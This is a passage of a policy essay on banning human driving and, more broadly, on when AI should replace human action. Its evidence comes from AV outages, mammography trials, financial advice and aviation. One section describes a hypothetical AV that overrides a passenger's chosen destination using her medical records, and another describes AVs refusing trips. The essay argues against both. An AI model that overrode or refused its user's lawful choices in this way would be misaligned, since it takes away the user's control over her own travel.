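On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. One resident counted five crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it was suspending service, and said its cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025).

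The cars hadn't broken down during the blackout, but they asked for remote help faster than staff could answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If, for example, a team can answer 100 requests an hour and usually gets 70, waits are short. If a blackout raises the number to 150, the backlog grows by 50 an hour, and after four hours a new request waits two hours.

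The stopped cars then got in one another's way. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent, according to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. But Philip Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't now demand some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake (LexisNexis). He has a point, since an earthquake could also block roads and cut the phone networks that remote staff rely on.

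Crash rates per mile are a poor measure of this kind of failure. Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars in the area at the time. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about one stops each day, and the chance of ten or more stopping on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If they all depend on one shared system that fails with the same probability, all 1,000 stop together about once every three years, and none stop on other days. Both cases average one stopped car a day, but a tow truck can deal with only the first.

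Shared software creates the same problem more slowly. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, almost its whole US fleet, after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo had taken its cars off freeways before the recall, and they began to return at the end of July. But in November, California regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

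Regulators can more easily be strict with automated vehicles while people still drive. California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways without much disruption because human drivers could still use them. If everyone had depended on Waymo, the same order would have closed the freeways to everyone, and a regulator might well have hesitated to issue it.

A cyberattack could stop a fleet. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Some human-driven cars already face this danger, but a ban on human driving would remove the older ones that nobody can reach over a network.

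One safeguard is to have several operators and cap each one's share of a city's traffic. With four companies holding equal shares, a bad update from one would stop only a quarter of the cars. A cap wouldn't help if all four used the same phone network or lost power together.

### How many human drivers an evacuation needs

Suppose 50,000 people must leave a city within six hours for shelters 30 miles away. In heavy traffic, a vehicle might need two and a half hours to load, drive there and come back, so it could leave with three loads before the deadline. The number of vehicles required is:

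vehicles = people ÷ (people per vehicle × loads)

At three people per car, this would take about 5,600 robotaxis, more than Waymo had nationwide in June. At 50 people per bus, it would take about 330 buses. If every AV failed, the city would need about 330 people able to drive a bus, or perhaps twice that number, since some would be looking after their own families.

So the reserve of drivers could be small, around 1% of the number of people it would have to move. The simplest way to keep one is to exempt bus drivers from a ban, because they would then practise every working day. The city would also have to keep buses with steering wheels. The need for a reserve is a good argument against automating every vehicle, but a weak one for letting everybody drive to work.

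Some emergencies move too fast for buses to evacuate everyone. In November 2018 a wildfire reached Paradise, California, a town of about 27,000 people, within about two hours of starting. Vehicles had no time to return for a second load, and people fleeing in their own cars jammed the roads out. A town like that needs enough vehicles on hand to carry everyone at once, and they must work without a network connection. Household AVs could meet that need if they had manual controls for emergencies, though some users might not have driven for years.

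### A right to travel, but by what means?

American courts have mostly treated driving as something the state may license. In *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915), the Supreme Court let states require registration and drivers' licences because cars are dangerous. In *Miller v. Reed* (1999), a man sued after California refused him a licence because he wouldn't give his Social Security number. A federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that there is no fundamental right to drive and that a burden on one mode of transport doesn't violate the constitutional right to interstate travel.

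People who believe in a right to drive often quote *Thompson v. Smith*, a 1930 Virginia case. The court called travel on public highways a common right that included the use of "the ordinary and usual conveyances of the day", among them the automobile. It also accepted that a city could require driving permits, though it wouldn't let the police chief revoke them at his own discretion. This reasoning could eventually weaken the case for a right to drive, because if AVs become the ordinary conveyance, a person who may ride in one has what the court set out to protect.

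The US Constitution gives a driving licence some protection once a state has issued it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia planned to suspend the licence of an uninsured clergyman after a child rode her bicycle into the side of his car. He needed to drive to serve three rural communities. The Supreme Court held that the state must first give him a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable. Under a law that singled out risky drivers, each of them could therefore demand a hearing. A legislature could pass a general ban without individual hearings, and a court would probably ask only whether the ban had a rational basis.

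A ban would therefore probably survive a federal challenge in a city with good AV service. The strongest challenge would come from someone living in an area without AV service, because the ban would burden their ability to travel, not just their choice of how to travel.

### Treaties and the British safety standard

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. This was an obstacle for AVs until 2022, when an amendment took effect that treats the requirement as met if an automated system complies with national law.

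The convention would also complicate a ban on human driving, because countries that join it must admit visiting vehicles whose drivers hold valid permits. The United States is not a party to it, but has similar duties under the 1949 Geneva Convention. Neither treaty stops a government from banning its own residents from driving. Germany could stop Germans from driving, but would still have to let a French tourist drive to Munich unless it renegotiated or left the treaty. Banning human driving in a single district would be easier, because visitors must obey local traffic rules.

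Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows AVs to be authorised without restricting anybody's driving. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety will improve overall. This standard is higher than that of the average driver. It is close to the one British law already applies to people, who commit careless driving if they fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

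That makes the Act's standard a poor threshold for banning human driving. An AV that only just met it would be no safer than a motorist who drove as the law requires, so forcing that motorist to use one would not improve safety. A government that wanted to restrict human driving would need a second, stricter test, such as evidence that AVs injure far fewer people than careful drivers do.

### What the polls can and can't settle

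In a survey published by AAA in early 2025, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9% a year earlier, and about 60% said they would be afraid to. People who live near driverless services seem more favorable. Obi, the price-comparison app behind the fare figures, surveyed 2,002 people in states with driverless rides, and Axios reported growing enthusiasm and trust. Obi's survey is weaker evidence than AAA's because its business depends on people taking rides.

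Neither survey asked about a ban, and pollsters rarely do. In a 2016 survey by the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book, 80% of respondents said people should always have the option of driving themselves. Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car then, so the number may have changed. But even people who come to trust and enjoy AVs may want to keep their own cars and oppose a ban.

Supporters of a ban can reply that opinion sometimes follows the law. In 1984, 65% of Americans polled by Gallup opposed compulsory seat belts, and most people now wear them. But legislating too early can backfire. Massachusetts voters repealed their seat-belt law in 1986, within a year of its taking effect, and the state didn't pass another until 1994. Voters would have more reason to resent a driving ban than a seat-belt law.

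Majority support might not be enough to justify a ban. *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy* considers whether self-driving cars should make left turns across traffic, which are quicker but more dangerous than driving round the block. The article argues that moral theory can't settle this alone, because people disagree for good reasons, and that surveys can't either, because how to treat disagreement is itself a moral question. It also matters who decides and by what procedure. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, a private company might have no authority to regulate it. By the same reasoning, a legislature could end human driving with a legitimacy that carmakers and insurers lack.

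The article's emphasis on individual freedom seems to favour drivers, but pedestrians never agreed to the current rules either. Leaving the law unchanged is also a collective decision, and it imposes a risk on people who may have voted against it. That is a reason to let voters decide openly, preferably first in cities where they have used automated vehicles.

### The campaigns of 2026 are against the machines

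Politicians are mostly arguing about whether to restrict automated vehicles rather than human driving. Colorado legislators considered House Bill 26-1286, which would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks, according to Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026). The foundation, a libertarian think tank that opposed the bill, traces it to two California bills that Governor Newsom vetoed. It said that, as of March, no state had enacted such a ban and about three dozen had explicitly authorised automated trucks.

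Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went further, telling Business Insider that "we ought to ban autonomous vehicles" and calling them unsafe and terrible for working people (quoted in R Street Institute's *Self-Driving Cars Becoming Unstoppable*). In London, on the day in September when Wayve began taking robotaxi passengers, the GMB union called for a slower rollout so that planners could prepare for the effect on taxi and private-hire drivers.

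Waymo's record makes Hawley's safety claim hard to defend in the cities it serves, but his claim about jobs is more serious. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other things may have changed in the city too, so the drop may not be entirely due to Waymo.

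Luis Sepúlveda, who sponsored the New York bill requiring a person at the wheel of every for-hire vehicle, told the magazine Reason that he couldn't support something that would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight. He added that Waymo would make billions and should "pay for the disruption". That suggests a cheaper remedy than his bill, a levy on robotaxi companies to compensate drivers, but today's fleets are too small to fund it. *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (Axios, 2026) reported 500,000 paid rides a week. A $1 charge on each ride would raise $26 million a year, or $260 for each of 100,000 drivers. The levy would have to be much larger, or wait until robotaxis were common enough to be causing most of the job losses.

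Where these campaigns succeed, a ban on human driving will be neither practical nor justified, because people will have no safer vehicle to switch to. Where they fail, the drivers who lost their work can still vote against a ban. A government that hopes to restrict private driving later therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to treat professional drivers well now.

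## When a better AI system should replace a person's own action

Machines may do better than people at tasks besides driving, such as reading medical scans, flying aircraft and managing personal finances. The dispute over driving suggests a way to decide when people should hand over such tasks, though the method fits some tasks better than others.

### Five questions

The case for restricting human driving depends on five questions, which can be asked of any task:

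1. Does the person's own action endanger others who haven't consented?
2. Have researchers measured the machine's advantage in the conditions where people would rely on it?
3. Does the machine give the person what they wanted from acting for themselves, at a price they can pay?
4. Would a milder measure remove most of the danger?
5. Could people take the task back if the system failed or their skills faded?

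The question of consent comes first because the answer determines whether the state can justify compulsion. If a person endangers only herself, the state would need to rely on hard paternalism to force her to use a machine, and otherwise should only inform her. The other answers affect what a legislator should do next. If nobody has measured the machine's advantage, someone should run a trial. If the machine leaves out something people value, the law could exempt those who would lose most. If people couldn't take the task back from the machine, a reserve of skilled people has to exist before the law changes.

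Dakota Digital Academy proposes similar conditions. It says a person must use a technology that greatly lowers a risk of severe harm imposed on others, provided that it doesn't burden the user excessively and no considerably better or fairer alternative exists. These conditions rightly include fairness, but they leave out whether people could reverse the change.

The table gives rough answers for five tasks.

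| Task | Endangers others without consent? | Advantage measured? | Gives people what they wanted? | Milder measure? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving where AVs operate | Yes | Yes, for Waymo | For many commuters | Alcohol sensors, speed limiters | While enough people still drive |
| Reading mammograms | Yes, if the patient doesn't know a better reading exists | Yes, for radiologists using AI | Yes | Radiologists work with AI | While radiologists keep practising |
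| Refusing an AI's medical advice | Rarely | Depends on the illness | Not if she wants a doctor's judgement | Explain the advice | Depends on the treatment |
| Managing one's own money | Rarely | Hard to judge | Depends on her goals | Advice she can ignore | Yes, but losses remain |
| Flying an airliner | Yes | No, because pilots are always there too | Yes, for passengers | Pilots work with autopilot | Not in mid-flight |

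### Reading mammograms

A doctor has a weaker claim than a driver to do things her own way, because she acts for a patient. A radiologist may be proud of reading scans unaided, but if she misses a tumour as a result, the patient is harmed.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and raised no more false alarms.

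The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates was 0.65 to 1.18, entirely below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance. The result therefore rules out AI-supported reading being much worse on this measure, but doesn't show that it is better.

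According to Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists in one trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Including interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the totals were about 8.0 and 6.8. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both should have had about the same number of cancers. The extra cancers in the AI group could partly reflect chance, tumours caught years early, or growths that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Like Waymo's record, the trial provides much stronger evidence about common outcomes than about deaths.

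The trial doesn't support removing radiologists, because at least one of them read every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a different study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%. That might justify using AI to free radiologists for other work, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer without them. A hospital can require radiologists to use AI as a condition of the job, so no statute would be needed for that.

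AI may have a larger advantage in diagnosing patients from complicated histories. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On those results, a patient might do better with AI alone than with a doctor consulting it, and current models are much stronger. But someone had already examined the patients and chosen which facts to include in the written cases. A trial with real patients would have to include that step.

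Hundreds of US hospitals adopted software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

### Liability and fading skills

Doctors might come to depend on AI without any law requiring it. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicted that malpractice law would push them to use it. A doctor is negligent if she gives less care than a competent colleague would. Once software diagnoses a disease better than doctors do, a hospital that doesn't use it falls below that standard, and patients it misdiagnoses can sue. Courts have quickly changed their views on new technology before. In 1910 a Washington State court excused a failure to use x-rays, which doctors then took only as a matter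 of extreme care, but by 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could be evidence of negligence.

The same law discourages doctors from disagreeing with the software. A doctor who overrules it and is wrong has to explain to a jury why she rejected the more accurate system, while a doctor who follows it when it is wrong can say she met the standard. Hospitals then save money by employing fewer specialists, fewer students train, and the remaining specialists have too many cases to check carefully. Eventually nearly all the data for training new software come from decisions made by older software. If the software always misreads one set of symptoms and doctors treat patients accordingly, nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

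A note published by Equitable Growth, a US think tank, objects that doctors can't drop out in this way because they judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. The objection is good for cancer screening, where a missed tumour usually grows until someone finds it, but weaker for treatment, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on a different drug. Driving has less of this problem than medicine, since people can see a crash whether or not anyone still drives by hand.

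Froomkin and colleagues want the legal standard of care to require both the software and a meaningful review by a doctor, which they accept would be expensive. A more serious worry is that the review may not work. In an experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than real software would be, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. Together with the GPT-4 trial, though, the experiment suggests that doctors can accept a machine's mistakes and also fail to benefit from its correct answers.

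The evidence that skills fade is mixed. As described earlier, Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their centres introduced it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using similar software. The six experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of patients before using it and 27.2% after, and the margin of error makes a drop as steep as the Polish one unlikely. The seven less experienced doctors improved while using the software, but the trial found no lasting gain or loss. Each doctor was meant to do only about 100 examinations with AI, so the trial can't show what happens after ten years of use.

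Sánchez suggests testing doctors' unassisted performance as a safety check. For example, a hospital could have radiologists read one scan in twenty before they see the software's result. This would keep them in practice and produce data independent of the software.

English law may put less pressure on doctors to use AI than Froomkin and colleagues expect in the United States. Under the 1957 *Bolam* test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, though a later case, *Bolitho*, requires that opinion to have a logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's note on new legal guidance, concludes that *Bolam* still applies when doctors use AI. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average results alone don't oblige a doctor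 to use or follow AI. In her view, the duty arises only once an institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge its output. She also warns that a better average can hide worse results for a minority of patients. Similarly, an automated car that is safer on average can be worse for the best drivers.

Her demand for transparency makes more sense for doctors than for AV passengers. Doctors have to decide whether to accept a particular diagnosis, and they can't do that well without some idea of the reasons for it. Passengers don't approve each turn, so a good crash record is enough for them. Losing skill is also more dangerous in medicine, because doctors who can no longer read scans can't check the software, while robotaxi passengers don't need to know how to drive.

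### A patient who says no

A patient who rejects an AI's advice about her own illness bears the risk herself, like the man driving alone through the desert. She may refuse the advice if she understands it, however accurate the AI is. This changes if she has an infectious disease or is deciding for her child, because someone else then bears the risk.

Some patients object to a doctor using AI at all. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish asking a hospital not to feed one's records to the software from asking it to provide a complete service without AI. They think patients have a strong claim to the first, especially where privacy is at stake, but that the second is harder to justify because it uses staff and money that other patients need.

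The second request may be easy to grant at first. If AI cuts radiologists' reading by 44%, as it did in Sweden, and one woman in ten insists on two human readers, the reduction is still about 40%. The request becomes hard to grant once hospitals no longer employ enough radiologists. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a British pilot survey, asked whether patients could still refuse if humans had become "deskilled or not available". *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse means something only when a reasonable alternative exists. Similarly, exempting people with a severe fear of AVs from a driving ban would not help them if nobody sold cars with steering wheels.

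### Managing one's own money

People who handle their money badly mostly hurt themselves, so the case for forcing them to let a better AI system manage it is weak. There are exceptions, such as a father who gambles away the rent, or a trustee who invests for someone else and so, like a doctor, acts on another person's behalf.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written several papers on how AI could help people without compelling them. The earliest, *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024), describes "choice engines", AI tools that help consumers who lack information or make predictable mistakes. He says they might spare people large losses of money, health or time. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that such tools can respect freedom of choice because they tailor their advice to each person and leave the decision to that person. He also warns that companies could use them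 to manipulate people.

It can be hard to tell a mistake from an unusual goal. Suppose a woman keeps $5,000 in a savings account paying 1% while owing $5,000 on a credit card at 22%. Paying off the card would save her about $1,050 a year, and most advisers, human or AI, would tell her to do it. But she may be planning to leave her husband and need cash that he can't block. A tool that tells her she could save $1,050 and lets her decide helps her in either case, while one that moved the money automatically could keep her from leaving.

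*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational AI as a fiduciary, an adviser with a duty to put the client's interests first. The AI would not act as a moral authority, and how far it should steer someone might depend on how severe and likely a harm is and whether it would affect other people.

Some critics object even to good AI advice. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works". People learn what they want by choosing, and they may stop learning if a machine always chooses well, even if they can still overrule it. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people may be overwhelmed by complicated decisions without help, but may be steered by whoever designed the choices if they accept it. The worry about learning is serious for someone choosing a career or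 a place to live, but much less so for someone comparing interest rates.

Where a choice does affect others, Sunstein (2025) goes further in *Brave New World?* and says that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take those effects into account. A travel app could nudge a user by listing the AV first and showing that driving ten miles by hand puts about 70 cents' worth of danger on other people, using the 7 cents a mile from the tax section. She could still drive. But an app that refused to unlock her car would restrict her much as a ban would, which raises the question of who gave it that power.

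### Flying

An airline pilot's choices can endanger hundreds of passengers and many people on the ground. Froomkin and colleagues say that human intervention has prevented some accidents and caused others that the autopilot might have avoided. US rules still give the pilot in command final authority, and regulators were already worried in 2013 that pilots were losing their skills.

Ending human driving would be consistent with keeping pilots on airliners, even though autopilots already fly well. An autopilot's record comes from flights with trained pilots aboard, who can take over when something goes wrong. Passenger airliners have no equivalent of Waymo's rider-only miles, so the safety of flying them without pilots is unknown. Failure is also harder to survive in an aircraft, which has to land, whereas an AV that can't cope can usually stop at the side of the road, though it may block traffic.

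The law can discourage pilots from taking control, as it may discourage doctors from overruling software. Froomkin and colleagues cite a 1983 legal article that says a court may infer negligence if a pilot switches from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. The pilot would be in a similar position to the woman in Sparrow and Howard's imagined lawsuit, who is sued for taking the wheel of a self-driving car. But the pilot has a better defence, because airlines employ pilots partly to step in when the automation fails.

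A woman flying her own small plane over empty country is more like the Sunday driver. She bears most of the risk, and she flies because she enjoys it, so a machine that flew the plane for her wouldn't give her what she wanted.

### A law that requires AI is not a licence for the AI

Suppose a city requires everyone to travel by AV. A woman asks her car to take her to a bar, but its software has access to records showing that she is being treated for alcoholism, and it drives her home instead. The law requires her to let the software drive, but it doesn't authorize the software to override her choice of destination.

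Even supporters of the law have reason to object to what the car did. A legislature debated the law and published it in advance, courts can review it, and voters can have it repealed. The woman could not have known that the car would turn round, and nobody she could vote out had decided that it should. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define what flourishing means, and a company that builds its own answer into a car bypasses that question.

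The evidence for the law doesn't support the override either. Waymo's record shows that its software drives more safely than people, but not that it can tell when to disobey a passenger. That would require a separate prediction about one person, and even an accurate system would often stop people it shouldn't. Suppose that on one ride in 10,000 the passenger is about to seriously harm herself, and the software detects 99% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of other passengers. At 500,000 rides a week, it would rightly stop about 50 people each week and wrongly stop about 5,000.

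Machines can still act against a person's wishes under rules people made in advance. Automatic emergency braking stops a car even if the driver's foot is on the accelerator, but it does one narrow thing that regulators can test and drivers can know about. A legislature could similarly let an AV take an unconscious passenger to hospital, since she can't decide for herself and nearly everyone would want it.

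A refusal is usually milder than an override. If an AV won't exceed the speed limit, the passenger can still go where she likes. But if human driving is illegal and every AV company refuses to take her somewhere, she can't get there by car. A law that requires AVs should therefore also limit the reasons an AV may refuse a trip and give passengers a quick way to appeal.

When software is unsure what someone wants, it can ask. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, lists ways an AI can return a decision to the user, such as asking what matters most to them or saying that the choice is theirs. The car could have asked the woman whether she still wanted to go to the bar, and taken her there if she did.

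### Is driving a misleading example?

Driving performance is unusually easy to measure. Nearly everyone agrees that a good trip gets people where they are going without hurting anyone. Crashes are immediately obvious, police and insurers record many of them, and millions of similar trips allow fair comparisons. By contrast, the Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening followed women for two years and still couldn't show whether AI saved lives.

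When a goal is hard to measure, designers may choose a convenient substitute. Sánchez describes software that US health services used to pick out patients who needed extra care, which estimated how ill people were from how much had been spent on them. Because less is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the software passed over many who needed help. Researchers who studied 49,618 patients estimated that measuring illness directly would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted spending well, so testing it against that target would have made it look successful.

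Even driving has goals that crash rates don't measure. Dakota Digital Academy cites a survey in which 91% of respondents said being considerate to other road users matters as much as following the formal rules.

This is a good reason not to treat driving as typical. If people disagree about what a task is for, a machine's measured advantage covers only some of its purposes, and a law requiring the machine would favour those purposes at the expense of the others. For example, a law that made everyone let AI invest their savings for the highest return would override people who would rather lend the money to a brother starting a business.

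Driving is in one respect harder to hand over to AI than most tasks, because many people love to do it. Few women, by contrast, would miss having a second radiologist read their mammogram. Some tasks may therefore be easier to hand over than driving, if someone can measure what matters about them and the people who bear the risk have a say.
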